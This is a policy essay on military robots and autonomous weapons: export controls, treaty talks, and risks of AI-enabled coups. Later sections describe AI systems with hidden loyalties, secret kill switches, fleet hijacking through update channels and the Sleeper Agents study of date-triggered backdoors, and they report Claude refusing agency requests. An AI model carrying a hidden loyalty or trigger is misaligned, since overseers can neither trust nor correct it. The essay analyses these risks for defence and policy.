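To slow a rival, a government has to control what leaves its own territory.

The United States has two main systems for licensing exports. The State Department licenses military equipment, so an American company needs its permission to sell an armed ground robot abroad. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the country and the buyer. Even an ordinary part may need one if the buyer is on the department's list of companies it considers a security risk. Large drones also fall under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries.

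The controls on AI chips have changed most often. From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to ship the most advanced ones to China, and the Commerce Department usually refused. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the department began to judge applications for such chips case by case.

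These chips mostly go into data centres. A rival that can't get enough of them will find it harder to train the software that lets robots recognise targets or cross rough ground. But much smaller computers can run the software once it is trained, and remotely operated robots hardly need it. Chip controls could therefore slow the development of the most autonomous robots without affecting most of today's machines.

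Controls against Russia include much simpler goods. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan keep a common list of 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. The list includes basic electronics and ball bearings, which are closer to what a ground robot is made of.

China can put more pressure on the makers of robot bodies because it produces so many of the parts. Since September 2023 it has required export licences for certain drones, engines, cameras and radio equipment, and a year later it added other parts, including precise motion sensors. It also forbids the export of any civilian drone that the seller knows is for military use. Ukraine's drones and robots still depend heavily on Chinese parts, so many parts evidently get past these controls.

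Rare-earth magnets may matter even more for ground robots and humanoids. They make electric motors small and strong, and a humanoid has dozens of motors. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. The licensing held up an American company's robot. Elon Musk told investors that month that the rule had affected Tesla's Optimus humanoid, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use.

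In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, including on some products made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended them for a year in November, after a trade truce with Washington. Both governments have used export controls partly as bargaining chips. This makes the controls less useful for denying supplies, because a rival that expects a cut-off can stock up whenever they are relaxed.

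### Objections and the government's replies

#### Allies and researchers

The import ban treats a South Korean robot like a Chinese one. The Pentagon's purchasing rules give credit for components from certain friendly countries, but the FCC's test does not. A robot assembled in Ohio with 34 percent Chinese parts passes, while the same robot with 40 percent South Korean parts fails. If the danger is dependence on China or a Chinese backdoor, these results should be reversed. The government already had a better model in its rule on internet-connected cars, which targets links to China or Russia.

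Its reply is that foreign producers can apply for approval, and the approvals for Husqvarna and T-Robotics show that this can work within weeks or months. They also show that an ally has to promise to move production to the United States. That condition makes sense if the aim is to create American factories, but it does little for an alliance in which each country makes what it is good at.

The ban still lets researchers buy models that already have authorisation, but they may have trouble getting newer ones. The FCC has also proposed letting in only 40 foreign robots without authorisation for research and development, down from 4,000, according to K&L Gates. Forty would be enough for most university laboratories if each importer gets its own allowance, but too few for a company that wants to test a fleet.

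#### Chinese parts in American robots

American robot makers, including Foundation, also use Chinese parts. The ban lets them import parts freely up to a cost limit, so it only partly solves the supply problem. Production can stop completely for lack of a motor that accounts for only 5 percent of a robot's cost. A company could meet the 75 percent threshold in 2029 and still be unable to build robots without Chinese magnets.

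The government's answer is to raise the threshold in steps, which gives industry time to adjust. The October proclamation also mentions a possible programme to encourage investment in American production of parts. A list of the few components that only China can supply, with a plan to replace each one, would address the danger more directly than a percentage threshold.

#### Retaliation

Two days after the robot ban was announced, China's commerce ministry called it discriminatory and threatened countermeasures, according to Anadolu's *China urges US to revoke ban on foreign humanoids, warns of countermeasures* (2026). The ban does apply whatever the maker's nationality, as the FCC says, but Chinese companies have the most to lose because they lead the humanoid market.

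China has shown that sanctions on a single company can do serious harm. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its main source of batteries and had to ration them to one per drone for several months. Similar sanctions on makers of ground robots could stop deliveries just when an army needed them.

Carr in effect replies that waiting would make this worse, because a country that depends on Chinese robots in 2036 will be easier to threaten than it is today. He is probably right about the long run, but for the next few years the order of the steps matters more. The United States has restricted Chinese robots while it still lacks another source for many of the parts in its own, so China can still hurt American robot makers more than the ban protects them.

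## The case for limits that bind every state

A government that restricts its exports asks rivals to do without weapons it keeps for itself. Supporters of a treaty want the same limits for everyone, including the strongest military powers. Shared limits would weaken the argument that a country must build robots because its rivals will, if each government could tell whether the others were cheating.

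The main supporters of binding limits are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and about 100 states. They want a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. Its existing protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The new one would cover only autonomous weapons, not remotely operated robots.

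### What the treaty would ban and what it would restrict

The proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people cannot predict well enough, and it would restrict the rest. The ICRC contrasts an autonomous weapon with a bullet, which follows a predictable path once fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). What an autonomous weapon hits depends on what its sensors detect after launch.

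The ICRC (2026) wants a rule that would let states use all other autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are always military, such as tanks and radars. A farmhouse becomes a military objective only when soldiers use it, so under this rule an autonomous weapon could not attack it even while soldiers were using it. Since 2021 the ICRC has also called for limits on where, for how long and on what scale such weapons operate, and for a person to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

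Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked for a protocol that prohibits some systems and regulates others (Human Rights Watch, 2026). According to Anews, the coalition wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control.

A ban on targeting people would remove the hardest recognition problem for the software, which is telling soldiers from civilians. A soldier and a farmer may differ only in what they are carrying, whereas civilians rarely drive tanks. The ban would not prevent all deaths, since a weapon that targets tanks will usually kill the crew.

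For some familiar machines, the proposal would work roughly like this:

| Machine | Who chooses the target | Effect of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo robot | It has no targets | None |
| Humanoid with a rifle, steered through a headset | Operator | None |
| Droid TW as DevDroid sells it | Operator | None |
| Droid TW with automatic fire at people | Software | Ban |
| Harpy drone, which hunts enemy radars | Software | Restrictions |
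| Turret that shoots down drones by itself | Software | Restrictions |

### How many of today's robots it would affect

The treaty would affect very few of today's ground robots. Nobody appears to have counted them, but most carry cargo, and RBC-Ukraine reports that operators still control Ukraine's ground robots during missions. There is no confirmed case of a ground robot choosing and shooting a person by itself. The ban would therefore probably cover less than 1 percent of ground robots, and possibly none. The restrictions might apply to a few anti-drone turrets.

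The share is less certain for aerial drones. The Los Angeles Times reports that, according to activists, armed drones have struck targets independently in some conflicts, but that there has been no widespread rollout. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems that use AI, six of them for land. Three of the six were already in service, including the Estonian THeMIS, which can drive itself and may use AI for targeting. But the list includes systems that only advise or coordinate, so it does not show how many can attack on their own.

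A treaty that bans only a weapon few states have may be easier to agree on, but it would leave out most of the ways armies use AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that strict definitions miss most systems in use, pointing to drones that can switch between human approval and automatic attack. They want extra oversight of any weapon that needs machine learning to work and uses it to help decide on lethal force, even if a person approves each shot. Their proposal would probably cover a Droid with target-detection software. It would also turn more governments against the treaty, because it would affect weapons they already use.

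### Judgement and responsibility

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions to protect civilians. Supporters of a treaty argue that machines cannot yet make these judgements reliably.

A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target, so software that has correctly recognised a soldier must also detect whether he has surrendered. Proportionality is even harder to judge. Software might estimate how many civilians are in a building, but the value of destroying the building depends on the commander's plan for the rest of the battle.

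AI can also fail when conditions change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learns to recognise vehicles in forests and then misidentifies them in a desert. An army might not discover the problem before a war, because the model would pass tests in the kind of terrain where engineers had tuned it.

Russia's delegate replied at a UN meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" and can reduce harm. This is a fair point, because frightened or exhausted soldiers also shoot the wrong people. Only a comparison of machines' and soldiers' error rates in similar conditions could settle the question, and armies have little reason to publish one. If machines eventually made fewer mistakes than soldiers, this argument for a ban would be much weaker.

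Some governments would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons made no mistakes. Egypt's representative argued in 2023 that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. But governments that don't share this moral view have no reason to accept the objection.

One argument for binding limits is that nobody may be to blame when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The person who activates it may not know what it will strike, when or where. If it kills a family in a car, the commander can say that the weapon had passed its tests, and the manufacturer can say that the army used it in the wrong place. Prosecutors usually have to show that someone intended the killing or knew it was likely. In *Box V* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition welcomed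 a line in the draft rules stating that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

Opponents can answer that the commander is responsible, as he would be for an artillery barrage. But that works only if he could foresee roughly what the weapon would do, which is a strong reason to ban unpredictable weapons in particular.

### Stuart Russell's argument about scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised a different worry in his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC. Killing on a large scale has usually required many people, since a million rifles are useless without a million soldiers to fire them. Autonomous drones need no operators, so anyone able to buy and launch a million small ones could kill as many people as an army could. Russell therefore regards them as potential weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they could pick out particular victims and leave the city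 standing.

A strike with a first-person-view drone now needs three to six people, so an attack with 10,000 such drones at once would need 30,000 to 60,000 people. If the drones found their own targets and one person could launch 100 of them, the same attack would need 100 people.

This argument is about the concentration of force, or how much force a few people can use without the help of others. Those people might be terrorists, or a ruler and his closest allies, who would no longer need soldiers willing to obey. The argument holds even if the machines make no mistakes, and better software strengthens it, since a weapon that reliably hits whomever its owner chooses is more useful to a murderer. It also doesn't depend on the number of holders or robots, because a software update alone could multiply what one commander can do.

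Fewer people would be in a position to refuse at the moment of a drone attack, even if 100 people could not carry it out alone. Someone has to build the drones, fill them with explosives and move them into range, and Ukraine's robots need large crews and constant repairs. But factory workers who make weapons for a border war don't have to agree to a massacre, or even know about it.

Another objection is that the treaty would only partly solve the problem. If software proposed the targets and one operator approved 50 of them a minute, a small group could still use a great deal of force, even though each weapon might count as human-controlled. To prevent this, a treaty would have to require that operators have enough time and information to make a real decision, or limit the number of weapons per operator.

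The argument also fits small aerial drones much better than ground robots. A thousand cargo robots with guns would be slow and easy to see, and many would get stuck.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Governments do most of their work on the subject in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a report by consensus. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the agreed elements a few days later, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting:

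- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system
- confirmation that the law of war applies to these weapons, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement of human judgement and control, to make sure that their use is lawful
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on people being able to understand its use and expected effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

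These elements do not bind anyone, and the experts deliberately left open whether they should become a treaty. Like the campaigners' proposal, they combine prohibitions with regulations, as the French delegate pointed out. But the chair did not mention a ban on targeting people, and the ICRC was still asking for one in August.

The description was the most important advance, since governments had argued for years without one. Aurel Sari quotes and analyses it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It has four conditions:

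- One or more weapons operate together with technological components.
- The combination is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target.
- It does so in a way that results in loss of life.
- It needs no "intervention by a human being operating the system".

Each condition leaves room for dispute. The December 2025 draft required a "functionally integrated combination" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), and the June 2026 draft still had similar wording. Sari thinks the looser phrase "operating together" might cover distant sensors and computers that only feed information to a weapon. The chair said the new wording means the same as the old.

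The rules' scope also depends on what "capable" means. DevDroid says it can enable automatic fire on its guns but has not done so. If such a gun already counts as capable of attacking by itself, the rules could cover many robots that soldiers now operate by hand. If it counts only after an update, an army could keep thousands of these robots outside the rules until it needed them. A turret that shoots down drones presumably falls outside the description, because destroying a drone does not normally kill anyone.

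Several governments complained about what the experts had left out. Austria's delegate said a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and the group had deleted important paragraphs. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours changing the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Without that check, one operator could more easily approve many targets at once. France listed other omissions, including legal reviews of modified weapons, testing standards, and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

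### The votes in New York and the conference in Geneva

The UN General Assembly deals with weapons in its First Committee, where every member state has a vote. In October 2026, 163 states there backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews. Support has hardly changed in four years:

- 2023: 164 in favour and 5 against, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*
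- 2024: 161 in favour, 3 against and 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024)
- 2025: 156 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)
- 2026: 163 in favour

The resolutions differ from year to year and bind no one. Voting for one is also weaker evidence of support than promising to negotiate a treaty. By August 2026, just over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, and 66 of them were parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That number had still grown considerably since September 2025, when Brazil spoke for 42 states, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

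The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, with a treaty to follow within a year. Instead, the conference gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

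The verb was a compromise. The conference's president, Julien Thoeni, told reporters that some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. That word would have suggested that states had already decided to make an agreement.

Supporters disagreed about the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which only asked the experts to formulate elements of an instrument, but a state that wants to avoid binding rules gave up very little by accepting it.

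### Why some states resist a binding treaty

#### The United States

The United States opposes a binding treaty because it considers the existing law of war sufficient if armies apply it properly. That law already forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a commander who releases an unpredictable machine in a crowded town would be breaking it. A ban might also become outdated, or rule out a weapon that spares more civilians than the alternatives.

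In September the US delegate asked for more work on how existing rules apply, with subgroups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about what armies do. This is a reasonable way to improve military practice, but it can delay a treaty almost indefinitely. RBC-Ukraine reports that the United States later proposed a five-year period. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected this, saying states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

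Existing law is a weaker answer to Russell's argument than to the other arguments for a treaty, because it applies to each attack separately. If a million small drones each killed an enemy soldier, every attack might be lawful, and the law would not limit how many one person could order.

#### Russia

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions or bans. Its delegate said in September that humans should control autonomous weapons, but that each state should decide how. A state could then call almost any arrangement "human control".

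Russia also did the most to slow the November conference. Its objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to diplomats cited by the Greek site InfoCom. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told the Guardian the Russians had deliberately delayed the talks, while the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept. These diplomats were mostly unnamed and may have wanted someone to blame, but the cancelled meetings support their account.

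#### India and China

India voted against the first General Assembly resolution in 2023. In September 2026 it praised the experts' text but asked for more discussion before any negotiation. Its delegate said that states live in "different security realities", that rules should not hold back legitimate research, and that governments should avoid stigmatising new technology. India has nuclear-armed rivals on two borders, so it has good reason to be wary of a limit they might evade.

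China's position is harder to determine. It supports developing rules within the CCW, and the Guardian lists it among the states that support or would accept a protocol. But in 2018 China proposed a very narrow definition of lethal autonomous weapons, whose criteria included the ability to learn and expand their capabilities beyond human expectations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise this kind of definition because it leaves out most current and near-term weapons. China could support a ban based on its definition without giving up any weapon it is likely to want soon.

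#### American allies and Ukraine

The Guardian also names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as states that opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that European and NATO countries supported or would accept a protocol. France told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate a future instrument, but would work towards whatever mandate all states could support. Such governments probably object only to a treaty that would bind them and not the United States or Russia.

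Ukraine is among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one, according to LB.ua. It is the heaviest known user of ground robots, but the treaty would not restrict most of them. A drone that flies the last stretch to a target its pilot has already chosen could also remain legal, so Ukraine would keep much of the benefit that autonomy offers against jamming.

### Consensus and a treaty made elsewhere

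The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text were 52 percent of the membership, which would be enough only under majority voting. Opponents can also wait until the last night to ask for changes, since supporters would rather have a weak text than none. Austria's complaint about late changes in September fits this pattern.

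Consensus also has an advantage, because it keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks. Russia, India and South Korea want the work to stay in the CCW. So does South Africa, although it supports negotiations. Its delegate warned that splitting the talks among several forums would deepen divisions.

Treaty supporters have good reason to be impatient with the CCW. According to an official UN record, Austria's delegate noted in 2006 that five years of work had failed to produce a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines. The CCW has not adopted a new restriction on a weapon for about 30 years, although in 2003 it adopted a protocol on clearing explosives left after wars.

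Supporters have several ways around a veto. Article 8 of the CCW lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol. The 66 parties would be just enough if all of them agreed to use this procedure, but opponents would probably insist on consensus at the conference too. In September, Panama suggested looking into Article 8. Stop Killer Robots has suggested another route, in which states would start negotiations through the General Assembly, which decides by vote.

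Willing states could also write a treaty by themselves. They did this for anti-personnel landmines after the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to only limited rules in 1996. Canada invited other governments to negotiate a complete ban, and about 14 months later, in December 1997, they signed it in Ottawa. Another group of states banned cluster munitions in 2008.

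A treaty made this way could be stronger and agreed faster, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia, China and India all stayed out of the landmine treaty. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would have little direct effect on the concentration that worries Russell. Ukraine would face a particularly hard choice, because joining would mean giving up weapons that Russia could still use against it.

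## The case for limiting who commands robots inside a state

Even if every state signed a treaty on autonomous weapons, each could still leave all its robots under one person's command. Some researchers worry less about which countries have robots than about a president, general or company chief turning a country's robots against its own people. They want laws, contracts and the robots' own software to make that harder.

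### A ruler who needs no soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, warns that robots that obey one person would remove a check on people who seize power illegally or refuse to give it up. Such people have always needed soldiers to surround the parliament, police to arrest opponents, and officials to keep the government running. Any of these helpers might refuse, and a ruler who expects refusals may never give the order.

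Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors:

- Open loyalty to a leader: a head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him. Everyone can see whom the systems obey, and he can defend this as an ordinary chain of command.
- Hidden loyalty: someone who helps to build the systems, such as the head of an AI company, secretly makes them loyal to himself. The systems pass their tests, and the army deploys them as its own.
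- Exclusive access: a few people have AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking, and they use it to gain power before others can respond.

In the military scenario, a government automates its forces quickly, perhaps because it fears that a rival will do so first. The robots might then obey the head of state even when he breaks the law. Their makers might have built a secret loyalty into them, or someone with far better hacking tools might take them over. The robots could enable a coup without replacing the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other forces stayed out of the way.

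This argument assumes AI well beyond the systems of 2025. Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, and robots that can fight without people. No ground robot known to be in service is close to fighting without people. The Droid, for example, is slow and has to be reloaded by hand, so even a battalion of them could hardly take over a capital.

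### Which parts apply to remotely operated robots

Open loyalty is a matter of degree when people still steer the robots. Most ground robots need at least one operator, so a fleet of 1,000 depends on about 1,000 people who could refuse to drive or shoot. If each person could run ten robots, the fleet would need only 100 operators, and a leader could choose them for their loyalty.

A robot operator who refuses an order is also easier to replace than a soldier who does, because a supervisor in the control post can hand the robot to someone else, whereas a soldier who walks away takes his rifle with him. The supervisor can probably watch the operator's screen too, so the operator would find it harder to disobey quietly by aiming high or arriving late.

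A manufacturer can already build a simple kind of hidden loyalty into its robots, without advanced AI, by including a secret command that switches them off. A government whose robots have stopped working may be unable to defend itself against plotters. Making the robots fight for the plotters is much harder, because someone would still have to steer them.

Exclusive access depends more on how far the best AI is ahead of the rest, and on how many people can use it, than on the robots themselves.

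### Twenty commanders or two

A leader's unlawful order is more likely to succeed if fewer people have to obey it. Suppose the order fails if any commander refuses, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. If the leader needs 20 commanders, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If robots let him manage with two, the chance rises to 81 percent.

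The example assumes that every commander is essential, which is often wrong. The leader succeeds about 68 percent of the time if he needs only 18 of the 20 to obey, and about 99 percent if he needs only 15. Large armies usually have some units to spare, so a few refusals may not stop him.

However, the example gives each of the two commanders the same chance of refusing as each of the twenty. A leader who needs only two can choose people who are less likely to refuse, such as his brother and his oldest friend. If each of them has a 1 percent chance of refusing, both will obey 98 percent of the time.

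### Coups as coordination

The most doubtful assumption is that commanders decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that they mostly don't. He interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana and studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. He found that most officers want above all to avoid fighting other soldiers, so each tries to join the side he expects the others to join. Plotters win by making success look certain, often by seizing a broadcasting station and announcing they are already in charge.

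Singh also examines the failed Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters, who included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, sent tanks into Moscow. But television showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defying them from on top of a tank, and one of the plotters with shaking hands at a press conference. Commanders held back from storming the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

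The calculation changes a great deal if commanders share expectations about whether the leader will win. Suppose that four times out of five he looks sure to win, and each commander refuses with probability 0.025. The rest of the time he looks weak, and each refuses with probability 0.4, so the average probability of refusal is still 0.1.

| How commanders decide | All 20 obey | Both of 2 obey |
|---|---|---|
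| Independently | 12% | 81% |
| With shared expectations, as above | 48% | 83% |
| All in the same way | 90% | 90% |

Needing fewer people still helps the leader, but much less than the first calculation suggests. In the extreme case, where all commanders act alike, it doesn't help him at all.

Singh's account also suggests that a few hundred robots that are certain to obey might convince human officers that resistance is hopeless, which could matter more than the robots' firepower. But robots that obey only the official chain of command would ignore a colonel who announced on the radio that he had taken over, so they would probably make coups by junior officers harder. They would be most dangerous if the plotter already headed that chain of command.

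### When soldiers change sides

Refusals also matter when large crowds try to bring down a government. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when soldiers or police defected, and large nonviolent campaigns were more likely to cause defections.

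In the Philippines in 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos ordered his forces to attack rebel soldiers, whom huge crowds were protecting. Troops refused to fire on the crowds, and a helicopter unit sent to attack the rebels' camp landed there and joined them. Marcos fled the country within days. In Burma in 1988, by contrast, most of the army stayed loyal and crushed the protests.

These figures don't show how much the defections achieved, since some soldiers may defect because they already expect the government to lose. Still, Marcos could hardly have lost that helicopter unit if the helicopters had been drones controlled by a few trusted people. Protesters can't persuade a robot to change sides, and its operator may be too far away to hear them.

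### Objections and replies

#### Robots also need people

A ruler with robots still needs technicians, fuel, batteries, ammunition and usually operators. Policing a country with robots for years would require a large workforce, and those workers could disable the fleet by going on strike.

Technicians would be a useful check on long repression but a poor one on a coup, which may take only a few days. Robots that they had already charged and loaded for an exercise could work for that long. The technicians might also not know that they were helping a coup, since they would change a robot's battery the same way for a training exercise.

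#### Robots could refuse unlawful orders

In principle, robots could be better than soldiers at refusing orders to fire on unarmed protesters. Soldiers may obey because they fear prison or want a promotion, and robots have no such reasons. If every robot reliably refused, a ruler could not find a few units willing to fire.

Davidson and colleagues support this kind of design. But the ruler, or a company that works for him, may be able to remove the refusal with a software update, so the protection depends on how updates are controlled.

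#### Human soldiers have often obeyed

Soldiers' consciences have often proved unreliable. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion ordered to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland, in July 1942. The commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of the nearly 500 men accepted at once, and others avoided shooting later, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people.

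In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and the army sent his troops in under other officers, so his refusal did not stop the massacre.

Supporters of limits can accept all this. A ruler doesn't know beforehand how many people will refuse, and that uncertainty can stop him from trying. The Soviet plotters of 1991 had most of the armed forces on their side on paper, yet could not get them to act. Robots that reliably obeyed a ruler would remove the uncertainty. But the history weakens the case for keeping human soldiers simply because they are human, and it supports looking for checks that work better.

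### The supplier as a second commander

A company that can retrain, update or switch off a robot has some power to command it, even from outside the chain of command. A 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic is the best recent test of how much this power matters, although it concerned a language model, Claude, and not robots.

#### The dispute

In July 2025 Anthropic and three other American companies signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Pentagon, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans, which it called a violation of fundamental rights, and fully autonomous weapons, because it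 considered today's most advanced models too unreliable for them.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March under two laws. Such a designation lets the Pentagon bar a company's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

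Anthropic challenged both designations in court, with different results. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

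Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Unless the September ruling is overturned, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude.

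#### What the ruling means for suppliers

The two rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, does not require one, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The court found that the Pentagon reasonably feared people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

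The court also relied on Anthropic's influence over its model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But the judges found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The Pentagon has a serious point. An army needs to know that its equipment will work, and voters did not choose Anthropic to decide what the army may do. A company that can block an unlawful use can also block a lawful one, or demand favours for allowing it. A supplier with a hidden loyalty would have this power too, but would not disclose its conditions when negotiating the contract.

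But a government that excludes suppliers for setting conditions will tend to end up with suppliers that set none. In a court filing of 20 October, 17 former senior national security officials warned that the ruling could discourage AI companies from building in safeguards. The ruling could matter even more for robots, because if a product's ability to refuse is enough to make it a security risk, the Pentagon might exclude a robot for refusing unlawful orders. The case did not settle that question, and a court might treat a refusal required by law differently from one chosen by a company.

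The dispute also suggests that one company's refusal is a weak check. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Anthropic could keep its own model out of autonomous weapons but could not stop the Pentagon from asking another company. A supplier has more influence when no competitor sells anything as good, and the former officials pointed out that the Pentagon is still interested in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

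#### One intruder and many machines

An intruder who takes over a fleet also becomes its commander. A plotter has to bribe or persuade soldiers one at a time, but robots with the same software have the same flaws, so a method that works on one may work on all of them. One attack cited in support of the American import ban could spread between nearby robots. The update system is an even more attractive target, because every robot is designed to accept what it sends.

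Using different software in different robots limits the damage from any one flaw, but makes it more likely that some robots will have one. Suppose each software system has an independent 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that an intruder can use. An army with one system has a 10 percent chance of losing its whole fleet. If it divides the fleet equally among four systems, it has a 34 percent chance of losing at least a quarter, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything. A government that fears a coup should usually accept a higher risk of losing some of its robots to reduce the risk of losing them all.

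### Ways to keep command divided

#### Several independent suppliers

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If four companies each supply a quarter of the robots, a hidden loyalty in one company's product affects only that quarter. The remaining robots must also be able to intervene, since a quarter of a large fleet could be enough for a coup if no one else resists.

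The suppliers have to be independent in more than name, because four manufacturers that build on the same AI model, or take updates from the same contractor, could all have the same backdoor. Real variety is expensive. Ukraine's soldiers, for example, have to look for spare parts for dozens of models.

This remedy does very little about open loyalty. Four companies can each sell the president a robot that obeys him unconditionally.

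#### Robots that follow the law

Law-following robots would address open loyalty directly, but most of today's robots have far too little information to determine whether an order is lawful. A cargo robot carrying ammunition to a barracks cannot detect whether the soldiers there are going to defend the parliament or arrest its members. Even an advanced robot would have trouble identifying whose orders were lawful if two people claimed to be the lawful president after a disputed election.

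Simpler rules would be easier to build and test. An armed robot could be built not to operate in its own country's cities unless a second authority, such as a court or a committee of the legislature, sends a code. That could work for the United States, whose army mostly fights abroad, but not for Ukraine, which is fighting on its own territory and can't wait for approval.

Any such rule will sometimes block a legitimate order, the danger the appeals court took seriously. A rule that covers only the clearest abuses would cause fewer failures in war, and a government would find it harder to argue for an exception.

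#### Audits

Audits are the main defence against hidden loyalties, and ordinary testing is not enough. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A robot with a similar trigger could obey orders in every exercise and then change sides on a particular date.

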